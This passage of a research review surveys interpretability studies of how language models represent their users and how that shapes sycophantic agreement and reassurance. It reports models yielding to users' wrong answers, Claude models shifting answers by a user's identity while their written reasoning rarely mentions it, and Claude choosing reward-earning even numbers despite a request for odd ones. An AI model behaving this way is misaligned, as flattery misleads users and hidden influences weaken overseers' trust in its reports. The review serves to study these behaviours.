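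The edits also changed beliefs they did not target. On Llama, they flipped the other 12 attributes 37 per cent of the time, more often than ordinary steering flipped its own target. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style were almost parallel in all three models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical directions. If a researcher made the student seem more tolerant of errors and the apology became shorter, she could not easily tell whether tolerance was the cause, because the same edit would have made the student seem friendlier and more trusting.

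### The default user

The user vectors for different people are very similar. Their average cosine similarity to the overall mean was between 0.89 and 0.92, so only about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length distinguishes one user from another (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Holmov and colleagues call the mean the default user. The probes classify it as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning, but only the last with high confidence. They caution that the default probably reflects the conversations they used, which included many real chats, rather than a neutral starting point.

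Models also have default beliefs about individual attributes. Qwen judged 85 per cent of users to have a low tolerance for errors, and OLMo judged 82 per cent to be emotionally neutral. A belief that a model holds about nearly everyone might explain why it apologises a lot, but does little to explain why it apologises more to the student than to the accountant. An apology that depended on such a belief would also look much like stock phrasing.

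The three models represent differences between users in partly similar ways. The researchers rotated one model's user vectors to line up with another's and transferred them. In cases where the two models had disagreed, the second model's probes recovered the first model's belief 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. The similarity could come from similar training text or from the models having learned to answer the same 13 questions.

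### Stated traits and inferred traits

Researchers train many probes on messages in which users state their traits, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did in their experiments on stereotypes. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes also work when users don't state their traits. They built 15,000 messages by putting a statement about the user before an unrelated task, such as "I don't have much money" before a question about income tax returns, and trained probes on the model's activations.

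On new messages of the same kind, these probes had a macro-F1 of 0.98 or 0.99. On the model's beliefs about users in conversations without such statements, they scored 0.43 for Llama, 0.40 for OLMo and 0.39 for Qwen, where chance was about 0.34. Probes trained on the model's beliefs in those conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 there and 0.58 to 0.72 on the stated traits.

The strongest reason to distrust near-perfect probe scores from artificial conversations is that a probe can learn to recognise statements like "I don't have much money" and still be nearly useless for detecting when a model has inferred from indirect cues that someone is poor. If a steering experiment with such a probe failed, it would show little about whether the model uses that inference.

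The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because the two tests use different labels as well as different conversations. The first test scores the probe against the stated trait, and the second scores it against the model's multiple-choice answer. The second test also goes beyond ordinary conversations. About 31,000 of the 58,000 conversations in its collection were adversarial prompts, written to get a chatbot to misbehave. The researchers included them because hostile or ill-intentioned users are rare in everyday chats.

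Probes trained on statements can transfer well in easier cases. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiments, such probes predicted the gender associated with a first name almost perfectly. But a name is a single strong clue, and gender is a simpler trait than most of the 13 in this test. The poor result is probably more relevant to a student whose mood and inexperience show only in how she writes.

### How estimates of age change during a conversation

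A model also has to update its inferences about a user as the conversation continues. The 2025 paper *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tracked this in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, using probes for four age groups: child, adolescent, adult and older adult. The probes were trained on the role-played conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, with "I think the age of this user is" added at the end.

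Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 96 conversations in which a different user takes over after two messages. In half of them, the first user announces the change. For example, a child who has been asking about dinosaurs says he is going to bed and his mother is taking over the computer. In the other half, the change is unannounced. For example, a child talks about his teddy bear, and then someone else needs a memo about project deadlines.

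When the change of user was announced, the probe's reading switched to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took up to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age. Switches to an adolescent registered immediately in every conversation, but this may be because the probe defaults to "adolescent" when the clues are mixed, rather than because the model is especially good at spotting teenagers. In one conversation that went from a child to an adult, the probe read "adolescent" for a while in between.

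The unannounced switches don't show whether the probe tracked the user or the topic. A probe that detected talk of toys and talk of office work would have produced the same result, and the message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" was enough to produce a reading of "child". The mother's conversation is a better test because she is an adult who keeps talking about dinosaurs and asks for activities for a six-year-old. The readings in announced switches like hers did move to "adult", but the probe might have been responding to the word "mother". A reader of the post raised a similar concern, that the topic and the added sentence might account for the probe's readings.

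When asked which of the four groups the user belonged to, the model overwhelmingly chose "child", even for users whose age the probes could classify. It did little better when it could answer with a code word for each group. Steering towards the correct age group improved its answers, and steering away made them worse. The experiment's author concluded that the model encodes age but has trouble reporting it. The order of the options may also have contributed, because the question always listed "child" first and models often favour an option because of its position.

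### Whether the question creates the belief

The age experiment shows how unreliable a model's answers about its user can be, which is a problem for any method that treats those answers as beliefs. A multiple-choice question may also create the belief it is meant to measure. A chatbot may have no belief about whether the student is stressed while it is correcting a total, but if someone then asks it to choose between stressed, sad and four other options, it can reread the conversation and form one.

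Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions because models answering freely may hedge, refuse or give answers outside the options, while a choice of letters gives clear probabilities. They asked at least four versions of each question and rotated the options so that each appeared in every position, which deals with the position bias that may have affected the age experiment. The models declined to answer less than 5 per cent of the time on average, and between 72 and 78 per cent of the versions of a question produced the most common answer. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the beliefs may still depend on how the question is asked.

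Consistent answers do not show that the model had inferred the trait before the question, since it could form the same answer each time it is asked. The method itself gives better evidence, because the user vector comes from activations that the model computed before anyone asked about the user, so the information behind the answer was already present. The second copy might still make part of the inference. If the vector carried only the fact that the student had a deadline, the second copy could infer stress from it on reading the question.

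The best evidence that models infer user traits in ordinary conversations would be that editing a model's representation of a trait changes its reply when nobody has asked about the user. Holmov and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They found that a model's belief about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request. No comparable result exists for perceived emotional state or tolerance of errors, and the finding about intent may not extend to them, because safety training strongly encourages models to form beliefs about intent unprompted.

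Open-ended requests can also force the model to choose a gender, even if it had not inferred one earlier, because an obituary usually needs a "he" or a "she". The default user's gender also depends on the method. Llama-3.1-8B's default was male in the multiple-choice study, but the main characters in stories about users by models in the same family were almost always female. It is unlikely that both results reflect a single belief that the model holds throughout a conversation.

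### Descriptions without a question

A method that describes activations without asking anything gives the model less opportunity to form a belief in response. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one at Anthropic and applied it to Claude models. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns a single activation vector h into a short description z in English. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for reducing

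L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. A description that omits something important about the activation makes it harder to recover, so descriptions should become more informative. The finished systems captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The descriptions revealed users' gender and occupation when these could be inferred from the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model reading the whole conversation would probably do well on the same tests. The finding therefore shows what the activations hold, but gives little evidence about whether Claude infers more than a careful reader would.

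Their most striking example concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language, in one case Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian well before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the users' messages into English but left the replies in the original language.

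Here an inference about the user, which no question had prompted, seems to have changed the whole reply. The researchers also checked five conversations involving five different languages and counted how often the descriptions named the language of the coming reply. That count can't distinguish "this user is Russian" from "the reply will be in Russian", and the faulty data could have taught the model either.

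The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, included a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. So a description of the student as an anxious nursing undergraduate might be wrong about the nursing even if the student is anxious.

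Later work has tried to reduce these errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) replaced the reconstructor's single guess with a model of the range of activations that would fit a description. Training the verbaliser against that range limited the growth of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also reduced false claims by using a version that draws on several layers and positions. They found that training for too long can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

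Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare their verbaliser with asking Claude a follow-up question to find out whether it realises that it is being tested. A follow-up question lets Claude connect clues that it had not connected while writing its reply. The verbaliser receives one activation and not the conversation, so they expect it to add fewer inferences of its own, though they call this speculation. They also trained decoders to answer questions, using Pan and colleagues' data, and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10 per cent in either direction. Asking whether the user is Russian can also lead a decoder to say yes.

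Researchers checked the descriptions of test awareness by steering Claude towards and away from it and by making the tests more realistic. The descriptions generally changed as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that such checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between a test and real use. But a description can track a state without correctly identifying what that state represents. For example, a description that mentioned a "distressed student" whenever someone wrote in lower case about a deadline might be tracking the writing style and topic rather than distress.

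The method can also be used to edit activations, and one experiment is relevant to whether models seek approval. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward. Claude almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, used the reconstructor to turn the change into a steering direction, and applied it. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit of the same kind. This edit is close to one that would test the strategic explanation, because it changes how the model represents the reward and leaves the request alone. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public service. The reward also came from a formula in the system prompt, not from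 anything the model had inferred about what a user would like.

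## Expertise, reputation and stated opinions

When the accountant writes that the total should be 2,105, she gives the chatbot her opinion and a hint that she is good with figures. If the chatbot used its user model to decide whether to agree, it should be more likely to agree with her than with a nervous student who gave the same opinion. Several groups have tested this by keeping the opinion fixed and changing who holds it.

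### The same opinion from a beginner and an expert

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, the user states a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before a multiple-choice question from one of 57 academic subjects. Seven models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, picked the user's wrong answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Rates for individual models ranged from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent.

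Some users also introduced themselves, for example as a novice who had just started on statistics or as a recognised authority in computational linguistics. According to the main text, the user's level of expertise changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4 percentage points. The appendix shows a larger difference for Pythia 6.9B, which agreed with beginners 51.3 per cent of the time and with advanced users 58.5 per cent. The other six models agreed with advanced users as often as with beginners or slightly less often. Across all seven models, agreement averaged 62.8 per cent for beginners and 62.3 per cent for advanced users.

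Seo and colleagues found the same on a larger set of factual questions. Accuracy varied by at most 0.02 among users who claimed expertise in the subject, in another subject, or in none. Writing "we think the answer is X" instead of "I think" had a much bigger effect, even though "we" doesn't indicate how much the user knows. When X was wrong, the "we" phrasing lowered accuracy to 0.28, 0.29 below the accuracy without any opinion.

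These results suggest that the models respond to the presence of an opinion rather than to a representation of the person who holds it. A model that took credibility into account would defer more to a professor's mistake than to a novice's. Some of the agreement may not involve the user. Three of the seven models, Pythia, OPT and Falcon, were not trained as chat assistants, yet Falcon agreed with users of every expertise level at least 88 per cent of the time. It may have just repeated a letter that had recently appeared in the prompt.

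Medicine may be an exception. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five models on false medical claims in 1.2 million trials. When the claim came with the question, a model's odds of endorsing it were 1.83 times as high for a self-described physician as for a layperson, 1.91 times as high for a medical student and 1.18 times as high for a nurse. The pattern was similar when users objected to an answer the model had already given.

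Claimed roles clearly made a difference, but students had more influence than nurses, so expertise alone does not explain the effect. The effect was small in absolute terms, at 2.9 per cent of replies to physicians against 2.0 per cent to laypeople. Part of that difference may come from the very confident opening "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that".

### Where the opinion takes effect

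To find out when the opinion changes the answer, *When Truth Is Overridden* uses a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would choose if it stopped there. With *l* for the resulting score of each option, the researchers calculated

DS(x) = (l(x) − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l),

so the option in the lead gets 1 and the one in last place gets 0.

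When the user stated an opinion, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The two separated between layers 16 and 19, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. The correct answer never had a clear lead, so the model did not first favor it and then switch to the user's answer. When the user gave no opinion, the correct answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19.

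The researchers also swapped activations between conversations with and without the opinion. Inserting activations from the conversation without the opinion into the one with it reduced Llama's agreement by 36 per cent, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47 per cent. But they made these swaps at layer 32, Llama's last, where replacing the activations is close to replacing the answer. The swaps are therefore weak evidence of where the opinion entered the computation.

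### Whether the models register expertise

The researchers conclude that expertise has no effect because the models do not encode it. They compared Llama's average activations at layer 32 for beginner, intermediate and advanced users and for users who gave only an opinion. The cosine similarity was 0.997 between intermediate and advanced users and 0.903 between beginners and advanced users. It was −0.955 or lower between the opinion-only group and each of the other three.

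This is weak evidence that expertise is missing. Values so close to −1 suggest that the researchers subtracted the average of all the prompts first, as principal component analysis does, and one very different group can then make the other three look alike. Suppose the opinion-only prompts lie at −3 on one axis and the other three groups at +1. On a second axis, beginners lie at +0.2, intermediate users at 0 and advanced users at −0.2. The cosine between beginners and advanced users is then

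(1 − 0.04) / (1 + 0.04) = 0.92,

although a probe reading the second axis could tell them apart perfectly. Training such a probe, preferably at an earlier layer, would be a better test.

The paper's appendix also shows that some of the models can use expertise. The researchers rewrote the introductions in the third person, so that "a novice in high-school statistics", for example, held the opinion instead of the user. In the four instruction-trained models, agreement was then higher for advanced people than for beginners, by 11 points in Llama and Qwen, 9 in OLMoE and 6 in Mistral. In the other three models, agreement for advanced people ranged from 2 points higher to 6 points lower than for beginners.

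Models may also represent stated expertise differently from expertise they infer, as the poor transfer of Holmov and colleagues' probes suggests for other traits. A page of fluent technical writing might change a model's representation of the user's expertise much more than the statement "I am an expert" would. The steering experiment with Llama-2-13b involved education, which is not the same as expertise, but it showed that a representation of the user can affect agreement.

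### Experts other than the user

Models seem to defer to other people's expertise more consistently than to the user's. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave models medical exam questions with a hint that a person of a given rank "thinks the answer is B". When a wrong hint was attributed to a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 15 per cent on questions it had answered correctly without a hint. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had almost no effect. Two other models also deferred more to people of higher rank. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports a similar gradient for both correct and incorrect endorsements.

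Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, report that models yield more as the "perceived expertise of the user" increases. But in their authoritative prompt, the opinion comes from an attending physician or a panel of economists who have reviewed the question, so it measures deference to someone the user mentions rather than to the user.

Deferring to a physician can be reasonable, because a physician's opinion is evidence about the answer. *BASIL* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how much a third party's belief moves a model, and how much more the same belief moves it when the user holds it. The extra movement is harder to justify as a response to evidence. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, first-person opinions produced on average 13.6 points more agreement than third-person ones, even though the models took the user's qualifications into account less than a third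 party's.

The two kinds of deference are also partly separate inside the models. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be a domain expert, and found a direction in the activations for each. The table shows the effect of removing each direction in Qwen3.5-27B.

| Direction removed | Change in agreement with the wrong source | Change in agreement with the wrong user |
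|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |

Two other models showed the same preference, but in OLMo-2 the researchers could not separate the source direction from a general direction for the assistant's persona. The directions might partly reflect the wording of the two cues. A related edit, repeated with different wordings, also shifted agreement without changing the text. These models therefore distinguish the user from other sources, even if the user's qualifications have little effect on them.

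### Recognised people

A model may also recognize a user by reputation. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Transluce with 280 identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, and a quarter were invented people with the same employers. The rest were celebrities from other fields and invented members of the American public. The researchers ran Claude models in Claude Code, a programming assistant that can include the user's email address in the prompt. They supplied an email address, a folder name and a short note about the user's work.

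The four tasks had nothing to do with the user's identity. Claude had to:

- choose what to do in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would really do so;
- estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question;
- grade a chatbot's reply out of 10;
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful.

The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, famous people in AI got answers that were 1.4 points less confident on the dilemmas and 1.5 points less confident on the exam questions, and grades 0.11 points lower. Invented people with the same employers shifted the results in the same direction but by less, so the employer alone does not account for the effect.

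Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 points less often, and of the linguist Emily Bender's 14 points more often. AI safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects are not evidence about the people themselves.

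The researchers then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Her name lowered confidence on the dilemmas in 22 models, significantly in 16, and most models also gave lower grades. But when they ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th. An invented person with an email address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ranked second. The general pattern is therefore better established than the ranking of individuals.

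A judge model found that Claude's written reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84 per cent) and a suspicion of being tested in 1.5 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would almost always have missed the influence of the user's identity.

A further experiment compared labelled expertise with recognition of famous names. When the researchers described invented employees as people who test AI systems for misaligned behaviour, Claude's confidence fell by 3.8 points, but by only 1.7 with written reasoning turned off. The effect of famous names kept about 80 per cent of its size without written reasoning. The effect of labels therefore seems to depend more on written reasoning than the effect of recognition does. *When Truth Is Overridden* required its models to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning about a user's credentials.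 This restriction may partly explain its null result.

All of this evidence is behavioural, and it fits several explanations because Zhong and colleagues did not examine activations. Claude may represent Askell as someone who studies its self-knowledge and answer more cautiously, as a person might in front of an examiner. It may expect her to approve of caution. Or it may associate her name with writing about AI that often uses tentative language. The users in these tasks never stated an opinion, so the results show that a user's identity can affect Claude's replies, but not that it affects whether Claude agrees with the user.

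### The user's stance and the model's answer

A chatbot could represent that the student wants a total of 2,205 and still answer 2,105. If models represent the user's stance separately from their own answer, researchers should be able to remove the stance's influence without damaging the model's knowledge.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide the most direct evidence that they can. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user named a wrong option. For comparison, they also relabelled the options so that the right answer had a new letter. The model's letter changes in both cases, but only the first involves an opinion. They then copied in activations from the original question, one layer at a time, and measured

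recovery = (Δ after the swap − Δ before it) / (Δ for the original question − Δ before the swap),

where Δ is the original letter's lead over the new one. A recovery of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery for the relabelled questions stayed near zero until layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer, but for questions with an opinion it began to rise around layer 12. So the opinion had reached the last token several layers before the model chose an answer. The logit lens could not detect the opinion in those earlier layers because it was not yet in the form of an answer.

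A small set of attention heads in these earlier layers carried the opinion. Probes on their output could identify the answer the user favoured but not the correct one. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. Eight of Llama's ten most important heads were the same for trivia questions without lettered options. Mostly the same heads mattered when the user described an answer without naming it, so they track more than the letter of an option. Vague objections such as "Are you sure?" acted through different heads.

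Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, isolated the effect of an opinion in another way. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. (The name has nothing to do with users' expertise.) They paired each prompt that stated a belief with one that did not, supplied the same answer in both, and averaged the difference in activations to get a belief direction. To measure the effect on the model's choice, they left the answer open and calculated

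belief push = s(belief stated) − s(no belief stated),

where s is the score of the option that agrees with the user minus the score of the other option. If s rises from 0.5 to 2, the push is 1.5, and the odds of choosing the user's option over the other become about 4.5 times as high.

Subtracting this direction from each activation, in proportion to how strongly the activation contained it, removed 77 per cent of the push in OLMoE, 87 per cent in Qwen1.5-MoE and 60 per cent in Granite. A trained version of the edit removed 90, 63 and 32 per cent respectively. Telling the models to be objective increased the push by 8 to 29 per cent. The simple subtraction also reduced Granite's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 66 per cent of its original value.

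The belief direction is an average over many beliefs, so it mainly marks that the user has stated a belief and contains little about what the belief is or who holds it. In some models, edits using this direction can remove most of the stated belief's influence on the answer, which supports the view that these models respond to the presence of an opinion. However, the evidence comes only from multiple-choice questions, with edits at the token where the model picks an option.

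### Agreement and praise

Other studies examine how models represent agreement itself. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. In their examples, users made claims about simple arithmetic and facts, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5". The two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but their similarity had fallen to about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout.

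Steering could also change each behaviour with little effect on the others. Averaged over layers, steering towards false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 points and the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The separation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9. The praise result is the most relevant to reassurance. Training a chatbot to stop accepting wrong totals might leave it just as ready to tell the student that she is brilliant.

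It is less clear that false agreement has its own mechanism. Every example of it contains a false answer, so the direction might combine a general tendency to agree with a representation of falsehood. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not settle how it relates to honesty. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy captured agreement in general. With neutrally worded prompts, steering also reduced agreement with correct statements of difficult facts by 30 per cent.

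*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model accepts a false claim it had corrected. In opinion sycophancy, it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The researchers trained probes to recognise one kind and tested them on the other. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

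| Model | Probe trained on | Score on factual sycophancy | Score on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Gemma seems to represent opinion sycophancy and factual sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama represents them more distinctly. The cosine similarity between the two steering directions is 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by 19. A finding about how one model represents sycophancy may therefore not apply to another.

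These probes read activations at the end of the reply, after the model had either given in or held its position, so they detect which of the two it did. Two users with the same opinion would fall into different groups if the model agreed with one and corrected the other, so the probes cannot show how the model represents a user's stance.

### The user's beliefs and the model's own

Research using stories comes closer to separating what someone else believes from what the model represents as true. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used false-belief tasks, which psychologists developed to test whether children understand other minds. In a typical story, a woman leaves her keys in a drawer and somebody moves them while she is out. The reader knows where the keys are, but the woman will look in the drawer because she believes they are still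 there.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and the probes could distinguish a character's belief from that of a reader who knows everything. Steering the models along the probes' directions changed how well they answered questions about beliefs, including in tasks the probes had not been trained on, which suggests that the models use these representations.

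A chatbot's representations of a user's opinions may not be very robust. According to the survey, Bortoletto and colleagues found that representations of other people's beliefs became more accurate in larger models and after instruction training. But they still changed with details of the prompt that should not have mattered, while representations of the all-knowing reader's view were fairly stable. If a chatbot has the same weakness, its representation of a user's opinion could be less reliable than its own answer.

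Unlike a user, however, a character in a story gives the model no reason to please her. The method would need conversations in which the user's belief, another person's belief and the truth can be told apart. In the invoice example, one user could write "I get 2,205, but my colleague gets 2,105", and another could write the same sentence with the figures swapped. Both messages contain the same two numbers, and researchers could also vary which person comes first. A probe for the user's belief should read 2,205 for the first message and 2,105 for the second, while a probe for the model's own answer should read 2,105 for both. Researchers could then swap only the model's representation of the user's belief between the two conversations. If the total stayed at 2,105 but the apology changed, the apology would depend on that representation.

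## Reassurance and the assumption that the user wants comfort

A user who writes "Is it normal that I struggled with this? I feel kind of stupid" may want to know how hard the task is, or to hear that she isn't stupid. A chatbot that assumes she wants comfort will probably reply more gently. It could make this assumption without representing her age, education or opinions. The most direct evidence that a user model affects reassurance concerns this assumption, and most of it comes from Cheng and colleagues.

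### Asking models what they assume

Cheng and colleagues asked models about their assumptions in two ways. With the open-ended prompt, the model has to infer three possible "mental models" of the user, give each a probability and then write its reply. In one case, a Reddit user admitted to ignoring reserved parking signs at supermarkets and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to the user being annoyed by the signs, 0.3 to wanting reassurance and 0.2 to resenting social rules.

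The researchers ran this prompt on 500 messages from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets contain personal questions, including Reddit posts by people who were in the wrong. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers about personal questions and appeared in 12 to 16 per cent of them. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the assumptions about these questions, but only 2 per cent of those about a sample of ordinary chatbot requests.

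In the second prompt, the researchers ask the model to score the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. Five come from a psychological classification of the kinds of support people seek. The researchers added the other four because they expected these to affect sycophancy. The table gives average scores for three kinds of message.

| Assumption about the user | Expected effect on sycophancy | Reddit posts | "Are you sure?" prompts | Ordinary requests |
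|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | More | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Wants companionship | More | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Wants to belong to a group | More | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Wants validation | More | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Is right | More | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | More | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Wants information and guidance | Less | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
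| Wants practical help | Less | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Wants objectivity | Less | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The models hardly ever treated a bare "Are you sure?" as a request for emotional support, so they probably wouldn't treat the accountant's curt correction as one either. The student's message, which mentions being stupid and freaking out, is closer to the Reddit posts. Scores for emotional support and information can both be high, as they were for the Reddit users.

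These scores agree moderately well with human judgment. Three people rated 90 messages on the same dimensions, and the largest models' scores matched their ratings with an AUC of about 0.72.

The assumptions can also change during a conversation. Cheng and colleagues examined eight very long conversations between chatbots and six people who had suffered serious psychological harm from delusions that the chatbots had encouraged. When GPT-4o and Gemini processed these conversations, their scores for the six assumptions expected to increase sycophancy rose as the conversations went on. Llama-3.3-70B's scores fell, possibly because it performs less well on long texts.

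The researchers tested whether the assumptions correlated with sycophantic replies by having a judge model rate replies from 1 to 5 on three forms of social sycophancy: validation (comforting the user or affirming her feelings), indirectness (hedging or making vague suggestions), and framing (accepting the user's premise without question). Validation, the closest of the three to reassurance, correlated at 0.62 with the assumption that the user wanted emotional support. Framing correlated at 0.47 with the assumption that the user was right.

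A distressed message could produce both the assumption and the comfort without either causing the other. The model also writes its assumptions just before its reply, so once it has written that the user needs emotional support, it may write a comforting reply because that fits the preceding text. Replies that followed stated assumptions were about as sycophantic as ordinary replies, or more so. Cheng and colleagues take the increase as a sign that assumptions shape replies, and it does show that an assumption can affect a reply once the model has written it down. But a chatbot in ordinary use doesn't write down its assumptions, so researchers have to look for unwritten ones in its activations.

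### Probes for unwritten assumptions

The researchers trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to predict the assumption scores from activations at one layer, averaged over all the tokens of the user's message. They used scores from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B for both models, and also used Llama-8B's own scores for Llama-8B. They trained one probe per dimension for each of the seven combinations of scorer and model, which gave 63 probes across the nine dimensions.

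The probes for emotional support were the most accurate. On average they predicted 91 per cent of the variation in scores from Llama-70B's activations and 77 per cent from Llama-8B's. Much of that variation is between datasets and is easy to predict, since almost any method could tell a Reddit post about a family quarrel from a request for an image prompt. Separating high scores from low ones within each dataset is harder, but these probes still achieved AUCs of 0.89 to 0.94 for Llama-70B.

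It is less certain that the probes detect Llama's own assumptions. A probe that predicts GPT-4o's scores from Llama's activations has learned what GPT-4o would infer from the message, and Llama may not have made the same inference. Probes trained on Llama-70B's scores were the most accurate for Llama-70B, as expected if they detect its own assumptions. But Llama-70B's scores also produced the best probes for Llama-8B, and Llama-8B's own scores produced the worst, so the quality of the scores may matter more than which model produced them. Cheng and colleagues also don't report how well the scores can be predicted from the text alone, and words like "hurt" and "worried" probably predict the emotional support score well.

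The probes probably do more than count such words. The researchers took 300 messages and added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or "Assume the user is not seeking emotional support", with matching pairs of sentences for the other assumptions. All but two of the probes gave significantly higher readings for the first version. The two sentences differ only in the word "not", so a probe that only detected talk of emotional support would have scored them about the same. However, these prompts stated the assumption outright, and probes that detect stated traits can be poor at detecting inferred ones.

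### Steering towards "wants comfort"

The researchers then added each probe's direction to the activations while the model wrote its reply, at strengths from −4 to 4, and had the judge rate the results. The table shows how many of the seven probes for each assumption produced a statistically significant change as the push towards that assumption grew stronger.

| Steering towards the assumption that the user | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the user's framing |
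|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | Rose with 7 | Rose with 7 | No clear change |
| Wants companionship | Rose with 7 | Rose with 5 | Rose with 3 |
| Is right | Rose with 2 | Fell with 1 | Rose with 3 |
| Wants information and guidance | Fell with 7 | Rose with 2, fell with 1 | Fell with 6 |
| Wants practical help | Rose with 2, fell with 2 | Rose with 1, fell with 1 | Rose with 1 |
| Wants objectivity | No clear change | Rose with 6 | No clear change |

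Steering towards emotional support raised the validation rating at every step for all seven probes, giving a rank correlation of 1.00 between steering strength and rating. Steering towards "wants validation" also increased validation with at least six of its seven probes. A rank correlation does not show how far the ratings rose. The paper plots the sizes of the changes as curves on the five-point scale and describes the change in framing as small.

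Validation also fell when the researchers steered the model away from emotional support, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. However, the paper doesn't report edits in random directions.

Cheng and colleagues had expected steering towards "wants objectivity" to reduce sycophancy. Instead, it increased indirectness with six of the seven probes and barely changed validation. It also made the models more likely to go along with a user's wrong answer to a factual question and worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer. The researchers suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and therefore more direct. This explanation concerns the style of the reply, not what the user wants. A model that believed the user wanted objectivity should hedge less, because someone who wants an objective answer usually wants a clear one. The steering direction may therefore capture a neutral,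 impersonal way of writing.

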